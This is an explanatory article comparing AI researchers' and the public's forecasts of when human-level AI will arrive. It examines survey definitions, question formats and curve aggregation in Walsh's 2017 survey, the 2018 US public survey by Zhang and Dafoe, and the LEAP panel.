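# When human-level AI will arrive: forecasts by AI experts and by the public compared

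## What the surveys ask and what a forecast date means

Human-level AI is a general term for machines that match people across most kinds of work. Researchers have surveyed AI specialists for more than a decade about when such machines will arrive, and some have also asked people outside the field.

In surveys from 2017 and 2018, the public expected human-level AI decades sooner than AI and robotics researchers did. But in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, experts expect faster progress than the public on most questions. Either opinions changed or the surveys measured different things, and we have to look closely at what each survey asked to tell which.

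### Three definitions of the same thing

There is no test for human-level AI that everyone accepts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a count from two decades ago that had already found more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

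Anyone who runs a survey about human-level AI first has to define it. Most of the surveys compared here use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they define it differently.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, borrowed his wording from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, wrote its own for a 2018 survey of American adults, and the chapter *High-level machine intelligence* gives the text. The most demanding version comes from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote it for the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has since repeated among authors at leading AI conferences. From easiest to hardest:

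| Survey | What the machine must do | How well | Must it cost less than people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh | "most human professions" | at least as well as a typical human | no |
| Center for the Governance of AI | "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" | better than the median human at each task | no |
| ESPAI (Grace and colleagues) | "every task" | better than human workers | yes |

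A machine that could do six in ten professions as well as an ordinary practitioner, and none of the rest, would meet Walsh's definition but not the other two. A machine that did every task better than any worker, but cost ten times the wage, would meet the other two definitions but not ESPAI's.

The Center's wording is open to interpretation. The median human cannot perform surgery, so on a literal reading a machine could meet the standard with very poor surgery. A respondent who pictured the median surgeon had a much higher standard in mind. Walsh's "typical human" is ambiguous in the same way.

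The Center told its respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as serving on a jury. In ESPAI's 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave a similar instruction and added, "Think feasibility, not adoption." They wanted the date when machines could do the work, even if employers took another twenty years to buy them. They also asked a smaller group of researchers about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Researchers put this much later, although the two events sound nearly the same.

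Other things being equal, a harder definition should produce a later date, as Grace and colleagues pointed out when they wrote theirs. This affects comparisons between experts and the public. Walsh gave everyone the same definition, but the Center for the Governance of AI compared its American respondents with the researchers surveyed in ESPAI, who had answered a stricter question.

LEAP handles the missing test differently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI counts as reached once more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. The panel applies a definition under which a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is hard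 to place on the ladder because it sets a high standard of skill but leaves out physical work and allows higher costs than ESPAI does.

### Two ways of asking for a date

A fixed-probability question names a probability and asks for a year. Müller and Bostrom used this form in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, first published in 2014. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10% probability of HLMI, and then asked the same for 50% and 90%. Respondents could choose a year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". Walsh asked about the same three probabilities but offered only eight answers: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100, and never.

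In a fixed-year question, respondents estimate the probability of HLMI by a given year or within a given number of years. In 2018, the Center for the Governance of AI asked Americans how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 50 years.

Take an invented respondent, Ana, who answers both kinds of question in 2018. Asked for years, she says 2025 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Asked for probabilities, she says 15% by 2028, 45% by 2038 and 85% by 2068. Put in order of time, her six answers fit together:

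| Year | 2025 | 2028 | 2038 | 2040 | 2068 | 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's probability that HLMI exists by then | 10% | 15% | 45% | 50% | 85% | 90% |
| Type of question | fixed-probability | fixed-year | fixed-year | fixed-probability | fixed-year | fixed-probability |

Real people are less consistent than Ana. The two forms are logically equivalent, since each picks out points on the same set of beliefs, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers who got the fixed-year form gave answers that implied later dates than those who got the fixed-probability form. Nobody knows which form yields the more accurate forecast, so the ESPAI teams give each form to half of their sample and weight the results equally. Walsh used only the fixed-probability form and the Center only the fixed-year form, so their raw answers are hard to compare directly.

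### From answers to a curve

Joining Ana's six points produces a cumulative probability curve. Its height in any year is the probability she gives to HLMI existing by that year. The curve can only rise or stay level. If she thought there was a one-in-five chance that HLMI would never come, it would level off at 80%.

Subtracting the curve's height at one date from its height at a later date gives the probability of arrival between them. For example, Ana puts 40% on the years between 2040 and 2075. Her median is the year her curve crosses 50%, so she thinks arrival is equally likely before and after it. The most likely year can differ from the median. Ana's curve climbs fastest between 2028 and 2038, by three percentage points a year, so she considers those the most likely individual years, although her median is 2040.

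To get from many Anas to one number, researchers use two methods.

The simpler one takes the median answer to the 50% question, meaning that half of the group gave that year or an earlier one. Walsh offered only a few dates to choose from, so he had to estimate where the median fell between two of them. For example, if 44% of a group chose 2050 or earlier and 59% chose 2075 or earlier, the 50% mark lies two-fifths of the way from 2050 to 2075, at 2060. This is why his published median for AI experts is 2061, which was not one of the options.

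Medians are the usual choice here because a few people give enormous numbers of years, which distort the mean. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of ESPAI's 2023 data, reports a median answer of 50 years for a 90% chance of HLMI and a mean of about 457,000 years. An answer of "never" has no numerical value, so it can't be averaged, but a median can include it by ranking it after all the other answers.

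The second method averages whole curves, and the result is called an aggregate forecast. Each ESPAI respondent supplies three points, and the analysts fit a smooth curve to them, the cumulative form of the gamma distribution. Two parameters set its shape, and a least-squares fit chooses the pair that brings the curve closest to the three points. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on up to F_N(t) are the fitted curves of N respondents, the aggregate in year t is their plain average:

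F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

If one researcher gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and another gives 10%, the aggregate is their average, 30%. The headline date is the year in which the aggregate probability reaches 50%. The Center for the Governance of AI applied the same procedure to its American respondents to plot their forecasts against the researchers'.

A two-parameter curve cannot always pass through three points, and Adamczewski shows some individual fits that miss badly. But he finds that better-fitting curves barely change the aggregate. The two methods give different results. Among the researchers who got the fixed-probability form in 2023, the median answer to the 50% question was 20 years, while the aggregate curve for the same form crosses 50% at 17 years.

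### What "50% by 2040" does not mean

Müller and Bostrom's respondents had a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI. This does not mean that half of the experts think HLMI will exist by 2040.

If a hundred people all answered as Ana does, their median date would be 2040, yet none of them would think that HLMI will exist by then, because each gives it a 50% chance. A median date of 2040 shows only that half of the respondents consider arrival by then at least as likely as not. The median answer to the 90% question gives the year by which half of a group is close to sure, and in Müller and Bostrom's survey that year was 2075.

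In a different group of a hundred people, fifty might be certain that HLMI will arrive by 2030 and fifty certain that it never will. Their aggregate forecast for 2040 would also be 50%, but in this group half of the people do think it will have happened by then. An aggregate forecast for a single year cannot show whether people are individually unsure or split between two confident groups.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from uncertainty within each person and about half from disagreement between people. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers' median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, but the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. Adamczewski therefore recommends reporting two points on the curve, such as the years at 20% and 80%, along with the range of opinion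 among respondents, rather than the 50% year alone.

Dates can also come with conditions that people leave out when they quote the dates. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and ESPAI does the same for HLMI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports 2050 as its experts' median year for AGI, but that year assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their median year without the condition would be later than 2050.

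### Why anyone compares the two groups

Walsh wanted to avoid another AI winter. Funding for AI research had collapsed in earlier ones, when progress fell short of what people expected. He also took some comfort in the experts' later dates, which suggested that society might have more time to prepare for automation than the public feared.

The Center for the Governance of AI studied public opinion because it expected public sentiment to matter more for AI policy over time, as it has for American policy on immigration, trade and climate change. On that view, a public forecast is worth knowing even if it is wrong, because voters who expect human-level machines within ten years may want different rules from voters who expect them in fifty.

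For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues recruited experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. But knowing how to build AI systems is a different skill from predicting when they will reach a given level. Grace and colleagues note that the AI researchers they surveyed "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

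Walsh's advice relies more on the experts than the other two projects do. Tempering the public's expectations makes sense only if the experts' later dates were more accurate than the public's, and in early 2017 he had no way to check that.

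## The 2017 survey of AI researchers, roboticists and news readers

Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, ran his survey from 20 January to 5 February 2017. It was mainly about jobs. He wanted to check a well-known estimate that automation threatened almost half of American jobs. His question about human-level AI came last.

Walsh's 200 AI experts were authors from two selective conferences, the 2015 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the 2011 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). He suspected that Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll had included too many AGI specialists, and he expected mainstream researchers to be more cautious. The 101 robotics experts were authors from a leading robotics conference in 2016 or Fellows of the robotics society of the IEEE, a professional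 body for engineers. Walsh kept sending questionnaires to this group until at least 100 people had replied. The other 548 respondents were readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for a general audience. They came to the survey through an article about a poker-playing program.

### Seventy occupations, then a date

Walsh wanted to check an estimate from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne started by labelling 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine learning researchers, choosing only those they felt most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not, which resulted in 37 ones and 33 zeros.

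Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labels. It used nine measured features of each job, such as the finger dexterity, originality and persuasion it requires, to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of American workers in occupations that scored above 70%. When they trained the classifier on half of the labels, it predicted the other half well, so the labels were consistent with one another. But if the labellers shared a mistaken idea of what computers could do, the classifier's estimates would reflect that mistake. Some estimates also contradicted the labels. The labellers had classed waiters as safe, but the classifier gave waiters a 94% probability of automation.

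A figure quoted in newspapers around the world therefore depended on a small group's judgements of 70 occupations. Walsh asked several hundred people to judge the same occupations.

Each of his first seven questions listed ten occupations, with links to descriptions of the work, and respondents marked whether each was at risk of automation in the next two decades. He put the easy cases first so that people would not give up. The first question listed the five occupations with the highest scores from Frey and Osborne's classifier and the five with the lowest. The second listed the next five from each end, and so on towards the middle. Based on Frey and Osborne's published ranking, the first question would have included insurance underwriters and data entry keyers alongside surgeons and clergy, and the seventh would have included economists, bus drivers, maids and dishwashers.

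The eighth question was the one about HLMI, with the same eight possible answers for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance.

### The median dates

| Chance of HLMI | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers of The Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The news readers gave earlier dates than both expert groups at every probability level. The gap was seven to nine years at 10%, 22 to 26 years at 50%, and around half a century at 90%. The two expert groups gave similar dates at every level.

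Most of these years were not among the options, because Walsh estimated where each median fell between two of them. This method needs a year at both ends, which is a problem for the experts' 90% dates, 2109 and 2118. Both are later than 2100, the last year offered, and the next option was "after 2100". For example, if 45% of a group chose 2100 or earlier, 25% chose "after 2100" and 30% chose "never", the 50% mark is one-fifth of the way through the people who chose "after 2100". With these same answers, the median is 2110 if the analyst treats "after 2100" as 2150, 2120 if the analyst treats it as 2200, and 2180 if the analyst treats it as 2500.

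Walsh says he interpolated between the two nearest dates, but he gives no year for "after 2100". The medians of 2109 and 2118 can safely be read only as showing that fewer than half of each expert group chose 2100 or earlier, and the nine-year difference between them means very little. The gap between experts and readers at 90% is still large, since the readers' median was 2060 and the experts' was after 2100, but the answers don't support a more precise figure than "at least 40 years".

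The gap at 50% is more certain. The readers' median of 2039 means that more than half of them chose 2040 or earlier. The experts' medians of 2061 and 2065 mean that fewer than half of either expert group chose 2050 or earlier. The gap therefore exists however the medians are interpolated, but its exact size is uncertain because the experts' medians fall between two answer options, 2050 and 2075. Somebody who thought 2060 was about right had to pick one of those.

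Walsh later took a date from this range, 2062, as his own forecast for when AI would match human intelligence (UNSW, 2018), and he called his next book *2062: The World that AI Made*. The number may have come from averaging the two expert medians for a 50% chance, which gives 2062 when weighted by group size. In its press release for the book, *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018), the university wrote that "according to the experts" machines as intelligent as people "will be achieved in the year 2062". The experts had given a 50% chance of this by around then, and their median date for near certainty was after 2100.

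### The occupations

All three groups expected automation to threaten a large share of the 70 occupations within two decades, and the readers expected the most.

| Group | People counted | Mean number at risk (of 70) | Median | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 | 27.0 to 31.0 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 | 29.6 to 32.6 |
| Readers | 473 | 36.5 | 37 | 35.6 to 37.5 |

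Only 473 of the 548 readers appear in these results. The research group AI Impacts notes in its summary page, *Walsh 2017 survey*, that the absence of the other 75 is unexplained.

Walsh compared the means with t-tests, which compare the gap between two averages with the gap that chance would usually produce in samples of that size. The readers marked 5.4 more occupations than the AI experts did, nearly six times the standard error of about 0.9 implied by the variation within each group. Comparing the readers with either group of experts gave a p-value below 0.0001. The AI and robotics experts differed by 2.1 occupations, with a p-value of 0.096, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Walsh reports no such tests for the HLMI dates.

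The gap is very unlikely to come from chance, but it is modest relative to the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was 10 or 11 occupations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader would mark more occupations than a randomly chosen AI expert about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

Walsh notes that the readers' median of 37 equals the number of occupations Frey and Osborne had labelled automatable. This match gives Frey and Osborne only limited support, because two people can each mark 37 occupations and disagree about many of them. The questions also differed, since Frey and Osborne asked whether "state of the art" equipment could do the work and named no period, while Walsh asked about the next two decades. Twenty more years of progress should make the list longer, but Walsh's experts marked fewer occupations than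 Frey and Osborne had.

The disagreements were widest over professional jobs. AI Impacts lists four of the largest, to which Frey and Osborne's own labels can be added:

| Occupation | Experts who saw it at risk | Readers who saw it at risk | Frey and Osborne's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 12% | 39% | not automatable |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% | not automatable |
| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% | not automatable |
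| Technical writer | 31% | 54% | automatable |

Most readers and most experts thought that economists and engineers were safe, but about a third of the readers saw a risk, compared with very few of the experts. Technical writing is the only one of the four occupations on which the majority of readers disagreed with the majority of experts, and there the readers agreed with Frey and Osborne. The next largest gaps were over law clerks, market research analysts and lawyers, according to CIO's *Public fear of AI job disruption outstrips expert opinion*, a 2018 trade-press report. All of these are desk jobs, and most require a degree.

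Some of this may come from how people understood "at risk". In a passage that CIO quotes, Walsh accepted that computers might take over parts of an economist's job within two decades, but doubted that economists should worry much about unemployment. A reader who agreed with him on both points could still have marked economists as at risk, because software that did half the work might leave fewer of them employed. An expert might have marked them only if a machine could replace the whole person, which is the stricter test Frey and Osborne had used to label the list.

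Respondents who gave an earlier year for a 50% chance of HLMI typically marked more occupations as at risk of automation. Walsh concludes that the experts' later dates can explain why they marked fewer.

That is plausible, but classifying the occupations could instead have influenced the forecasts, since everyone did it first. Somebody who had just marked 50 of 70 jobs as at risk by 2037 would find it awkward to then say that machines will not manage most professions until after 2100. General enthusiasm or scepticism about technology could also have driven both sets of answers. Any of these explanations would produce the same trend.

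Readers cannot infer when a person expects human-level AI from the number of jobs that person marks as at risk. On average, the AI experts considered 44% of the listed occupations at risk by about 2037, but they gave only a 50% chance that machines could do most professions by 2061. These views are compatible because the 70 listed occupations were not a representative sample of work, and a job can be at risk before a machine can do it as well as a typical human.

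### The case for listening to the experts

Walsh's case for dampening the public's expectations is strongest when we consider what each group could see in early 2017. People outside the field mostly saw AI's victories. Google's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, and in early 2017 a program called Libratus was beating four top poker professionals. Each win looks like a step towards a machine that can do anything if you read only the results.

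People who build such systems also know how they work. In his article for The Conversation, which CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, republished on its blog, Walsh explained that Libratus played only the two-player version of one kind of poker. It relied on a lot of brute-force calculation and used a supercomputing centre to work through every endgame. Very little of this would help a machine repair a pipe or calm an angry customer. Even in poker, Walsh thought it would take a few more years for a program to play well against four or more opponents.

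The survey paper lists the obstacles Walsh had in mind: manipulation, common sense reasoning and natural language understanding. Roboticists struggle with manipulation every day, and AI researchers with the other two. The two groups face different problems but gave nearly the same dates, which supports his view.

Inflated expectations could also lead to disappointment. If the readers' dates were typical of the public and the experts were right, half of the public would have expected machines to do most jobs by 2039, and machines would still be unable to. Funding might fall long before then, as it did in earlier AI winters. On this view, researchers who correct inflated expectations early are protecting the work that would eventually meet those expectations.

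A list of obstacles is evidence that a problem is hard today, but not of how many years it will last. Natural language understanding was on Walsh's list in 2017, and machines have become much better at it since.

Experts have also inflated expectations. Frey and Osborne recall that in 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. The AI and robotics experts might agree because both professions share a habit of caution. Researchers who have heard about Minsky's forecast, or lived through an AI winter, have a reason to avoid early dates whatever they know about the obstacles.

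Walsh also needs evidence that the hopes of ordinary news readers affect funding for AI research, but he offers no data on this. Government agencies and investors decide how much money the research gets, and he surveyed neither group.

Lowering expectations could also do harm if the experts turn out to be wrong. If a government plans for human-level AI in 2061 and it arrives in 2039, the government loses 22 years of preparation. Planning for 2039 and having to wait until 2061 would mean retraining workers and rewriting laws too early, which is wasteful but easier to put right. Walsh worried that expecting too much could harm AI research, which is reasonable given the field's history, but expecting too little could be worse for the workers in his 70 occupations.

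### Readers who had just read about an AI victory

The comparison also depends on who the 548 readers were. Walsh accurately calls them "nonexperts interested in the future of AI" when describing his method, but in his conclusion he calls them "the public".

The news readers were a convenience sample and not much like the public of any country. They happened to open one article and then chose to judge 70 occupations, so people uninterested in AI were unlikely to take part. Of the readers, 36% lived in Australia, 29% in the United States, 7% in the United Kingdom, 4% in Canada and 24% elsewhere. At least 85% had an undergraduate degree, and 40% reported an annual income of $100,000 or more. They were young, with 59% under 44 and only 11% aged 65 or over.

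Walsh assumed that most of the news readers were not AI or robotics experts, which is probably reasonable. But he seems not to have asked them, as AI Impacts notes. A software engineer who used machine learning at work would have counted as a non-expert, along with somebody who had never written a line of code. CIO therefore went too far in reporting that a person's predictions depend on how much they know about AI, because Walsh measured which group people belonged to rather than what they knew.

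The recruiting article is a more serious problem, because it could have shaped the answers. Walsh wrote it himself, and CSIRO's copy shows what respondents saw before they clicked. He opened by reporting that humans had lost at another game. He listed earlier defeats at backgammon, chess, checkers, Othello, Scrabble, Jeopardy! and Go, and then areas outside games where AI was starting to take over, such as reading mammograms and transcribing Chinese. He wrote that this second list "increases almost weekly". He then asked whether computers would eventually take all the jobs and cited the estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk. Finally, he invited readers to take the survey and promised a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice.

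Right after the invitation, Walsh told readers that some jobs were clearly under threat already, naming taxi drivers, truck drivers, radiographers and professional poker players. The list of 70 occupations included taxi drivers and drivers of light trucks, so anyone who finished the article before starting the survey had already seen Walsh's answer for at least one of the jobs.

In the article, Walsh also explained the limits of Libratus, criticised the method behind the 47% figure, and said that technology would create jobs as well as destroy them. He advised readers to rely on human strengths such as creativity and emotional intelligence. A careful reader could have become more sceptical, but most of the article is about machines overtaking people, and its most likely effect was to make early dates and long lists of threatened jobs seem natural.

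Walsh recruited only the readers through a news story, which they had read a few minutes before answering. Their earlier dates could have come from reading the article, from differences between people who volunteer and people who don't, or from having less expertise. Walsh could have measured the article's effect by sending it to half of the experts with the questionnaire, or by giving some of the non-experts the questionnaire without it. From the survey as he ran it, we cannot tell how much of the 22-year gap between the AI experts and the readers comes from the readers knowing less about AI.

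## The 2018 survey of the American public

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, two political scientists at the Center for the Governance of AI, had the polling company YouGov question a cross-section of American adults (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019). Their survey avoids two problems with Walsh's, whose news readers had volunteered and had just read an article about machines overtaking people. Zhang and Dafoe had both worked on the first round of ESPAI in 2016, and they processed the public's answers in the same way as the researchers' so that they could compare the two.

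YouGov conducted the interviews from 6 to 14 June 2018, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary*. It interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000, matching them on gender, age, race and education to a sample from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. It then gave more weight to people from under-represented groups, to bring the 2,000 into line with the population on those four characteristics, region and 2016 presidential vote, according to the Center's *Appendix A*.

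The resulting sample looks much more like the American public than Walsh's readers did. Before weighting, 31% of respondents had a four-year college degree and 15% reported a household income above $100,000. Both shares were far higher among Walsh's readers. But weighting can correct only for characteristics the pollster has measured, so the sample is still skewed if people who take online surveys are unusually keen on technology.

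### Seven answers and a "don't know"

Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely HLMI was to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. Their definition required machines to outperform the median human at nearly all economically relevant work. Their one example was the "subtle common-sense questions" that a travel agent would ask. Respondents who had stopped using travel agents might have taken this as a low standard.

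The wording of the question mentions a slider running from 0% to 100%. But the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* lists seven verbal answers, each covering a range of probabilities, and "I don't know". To calculate averages, Zhang and Dafoe replaced each verbal answer with a single number, the midpoint of its range. The weighted answers were:

| Answer | Counted as | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 50 years |
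|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely (less than 5%) | 2.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Unlikely (5–20%) | 12.5% | 8.2% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Somewhat unlikely (20–40%) | 30% | 14.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Equally likely as unlikely (40–60%) | 50% | 20.3% | 16.8% | 10.1% |
| Somewhat likely (60–80%) | 70% | 21.1% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Likely (80–95%) | 87.5% | 10.7% | 22.3% | 14.4% |
| Very likely (more than 95%) | 97.5% | 7.4% | 17.9% | 40.9% |
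| I don't know | see below | 12.9% | 14.2% | 15.5% |

From these answers the Center for the Governance of AI published the following summary:

| HLMI exists by | 25th percentile | Median | Mean | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 54% | 70% |
| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 80% | 97% |

Nearly every percentile in the summary is one of the seven midpoints, allowing for rounding. The exception is the survey's most widely quoted number, the median of 54% for 2028, which no respondent could have given as an answer.

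### Where the 54% comes from

The number comes from how Zhang and Dafoe handled people who said they didn't know. Throughout the survey, they kept these people in the sample and gave each of them the average of everyone else's answers, which was 54.1% for the ten-year question.

The median forecast of a 54% chance of HLMI by 2028 falls among respondents who gave no forecast. On the ten-year question, 47.8% of respondents chose 50% or lower. Another 13% didn't know or skipped the question, and were counted as answering 54.1%. When all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the middle one is in this second group.

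With the "don't know" answers excluded, the median forecast is 50%, the answer labelled "equally likely as unlikely". Of those who gave a forecast, 45% thought HLMI more likely than not within ten years, 32% thought it less likely than not, and 23% chose the middle answer. The public was still far more confident than the researchers that HLMI would arrive this soon. But "54%" is more precise than a seven-point scale allows, and it implies that the typical American thought HLMI slightly more likely than not, when the median answer was 50%.

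For 20 years, the median also falls among the "don't know" responses, which were assigned the average of 70.4%. This makes no visible difference because 70.4% rounds to 70%, the same as the nearest real answer. For 50 years, the median is a real answer, 87.5%. Filling in the average for people who didn't know doesn't change the means.

### How 2,000 sets of answers became the year 2026

Zhang and Dafoe also wanted to compare the public's predicted date with the researchers', so they used the aggregate forecast.

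They began by fitting a gamma curve to each person's three answers. The curve's height t years after the survey is

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

The shape k decides whether the probability rises steeply at once or only after a delay, and the scale θ stretches the curve over more or fewer years. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. If a respondent's answers for 10, 20 and 50 years are p₁₀, p₂₀ and p₅₀, the computer looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

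[F(10) − p₁₀]² + [F(20) − p₂₀]² + [F(50) − p₅₀]²

Suppose a respondent chose "equally likely as unlikely" for ten years, "somewhat likely" for twenty and "likely" for fifty. These answers count as 50%, 70% and 87.5%. A curve with a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 40 years reaches 52%, 68% and 89% at those points, within about two percentage points of each answer. It crosses 50% after nine years, in 2027.

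Averaging everyone's curves year by year gives the public's aggregate forecast, which crosses 50% in 2026.

A 50% date of 2026 is consistent with a median respondent who gives 54% by 2028. If every fitted curve passed exactly through its respondent's answers, the height of the average curve in 2028 would equal the mean answer for ten years, which is also 54%. The mean answers rise by 16 percentage points between 2028 and 2038, or 1.6 points a year, and the curve climbs faster than that before 2028. At about two points a year, the curve would take two years to rise from 50% to 54%, so it would cross 50% in 2026.

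The survey's two headline numbers give almost the same information. The average curve is built from means, and the published median of 54% is a mean that Zhang and Dafoe assigned to people without an opinion.

One difference is that the curve leaves out the survey weights, because Zhang and Dafoe had trouble combining them with the bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times to see how far the result might vary by chance. Although the survey's main strength is its representative sample, leaving out the weights can't have moved the date by much, since they change the means by 0.3 percentage points or less. The raw counts in the Center for the Governance of AI's questionnaire give means of 54.4%, 70.7% and 79.9%, compared with weighted means of 54.1%, 70.4% and 79.7%.

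### The gap with the researchers

Grace and colleagues had applied the same procedure to the forecasts of researchers surveyed in 2016, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061. The public's date is 35 years earlier.

The choice of averaging method explains little of this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) recombined the 2016 answers by drawing a single curve from the median of the fitted shape parameters and the median of the fitted scale parameters. That curve crosses 50% in 2058, only three years earlier than the average curve.

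The difference in question format matters more, and it makes the published gap look smaller than it is. Half of the researchers answered fixed-probability questions, which tend to produce earlier dates, while all the public respondents answered fixed-year questions. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the researchers' fixed-year answers separately. Their median probability of HLMI was 1% within 10 years and 10% within 20, while the public's medians were 50% (excluding "don't know" answers) and 70%. If Zhang and Dafoe had used only the researchers who answered fixed-year questions, the researchers' date would have been later than 2061 and the gap wider than 35 years.

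Part of the difference at ten years comes from the answer scale in the public survey. An American who agreed with the median researcher's 1% had to choose "very unlikely", which counted as 2.5%. This raised few people's estimates, because only 4.5% of respondents chose that answer.

### Whether the definitions explain it

The researchers had answered a question with a stricter definition, which covered every task and required machines to be cheaper than people. People with identical views about AI would therefore have given different dates under the two definitions.

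Zhang and Dafoe anticipated this objection and replied that the gap was larger than they thought the difference in definitions could reasonably produce, but they did not estimate how much a definition can change a forecast. Their own earlier work suggests that it can change one a great deal. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance after 45 years when the question was about every task, but after 122 years when it was about every occupation. Since two such similar definitions produced forecasts 77 years apart, a difference in definitions could explain a gap of 35 years.

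Zhang and Dafoe also cited a pilot survey from 13 and 14 July 2017, for which they had recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 44% chance by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. These are a little lower than the main survey's probabilities but far above the researchers'. Zhang and Dafoe described this as a similar result "using the definition in Grace et al."

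The pilot's published wording, however, gives a different definition: computer systems that work "with the intelligence of an average human being" and complete tasks "as successfully as the average human can". It doesn't require machines to beat human workers, to do so at every task, or to cost less. Under the researchers' definition, a machine would have to outperform even the best surgeon and charge less for the operation. The pilot shows that another group of Americans also gave high probabilities when the standard was low. Nobody asked Americans about the researchers' standard, so the pilot can't show what they would have said about it.

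Two other surveys allow a better comparison. Walsh gave experts and non-experts the same definition and still found a 22-year gap between their dates for a 50% chance, although his non-experts were a poor stand-in for the public. In late 2019, Zhang and Dafoe helped run a new survey of machine learning researchers that used wording close to that of the public survey. Zhang and colleagues report that it defined HLMI as machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task". The 289 researchers who made this forecast had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2018. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, almost exactly the year that researchers surveyed in 2016 had given for the much harder version.

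| Researchers, 2019: probability of HLMI by | | US public, 2018: mean probability of HLMI by | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 2028 | 54% |
| 2040 | 18% | 2038 | 70% |
| 2070 | 63% | 2068 | 80% |

With similar definitions, the two groups' forecasts were therefore still 34 years apart. They disagreed most about the next decade, when the public thought HLMI ten times as likely to arrive as the researchers did. Both groups thought it would more likely than not arrive by about 2070.

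This comparison is imperfect because only the researchers' question included the words "paid to do that task". Their standard was therefore still higher, at least for skilled work.

Zhang and colleagues also put the old definition, under which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, to 49 people who had answered it in 2016. Their 50% date was 2076, 16 years later than the date from researchers who got the easier wording. The definition may not explain all 16 years, because the two groups differ in other ways and the 49 had been slightly more cautious than their colleagues in 2016. Even if it did, it would account for less than half of the gap with the public. The difference in definitions probably widened the published gap somewhat but is unlikely to have created it.

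### How seriously to take the answers

The American respondents may not have had a forecast in mind at all. Earlier in the survey, they had chosen from the same seven answers to rate the chance that various global risks would do serious harm within ten years. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the mean probabilities for all 15 risks were between 45% and 69%. The means were 54% for water crises, 52% for food crises, 50% for the spread of infectious diseases and 49% for weapons of mass destruction.

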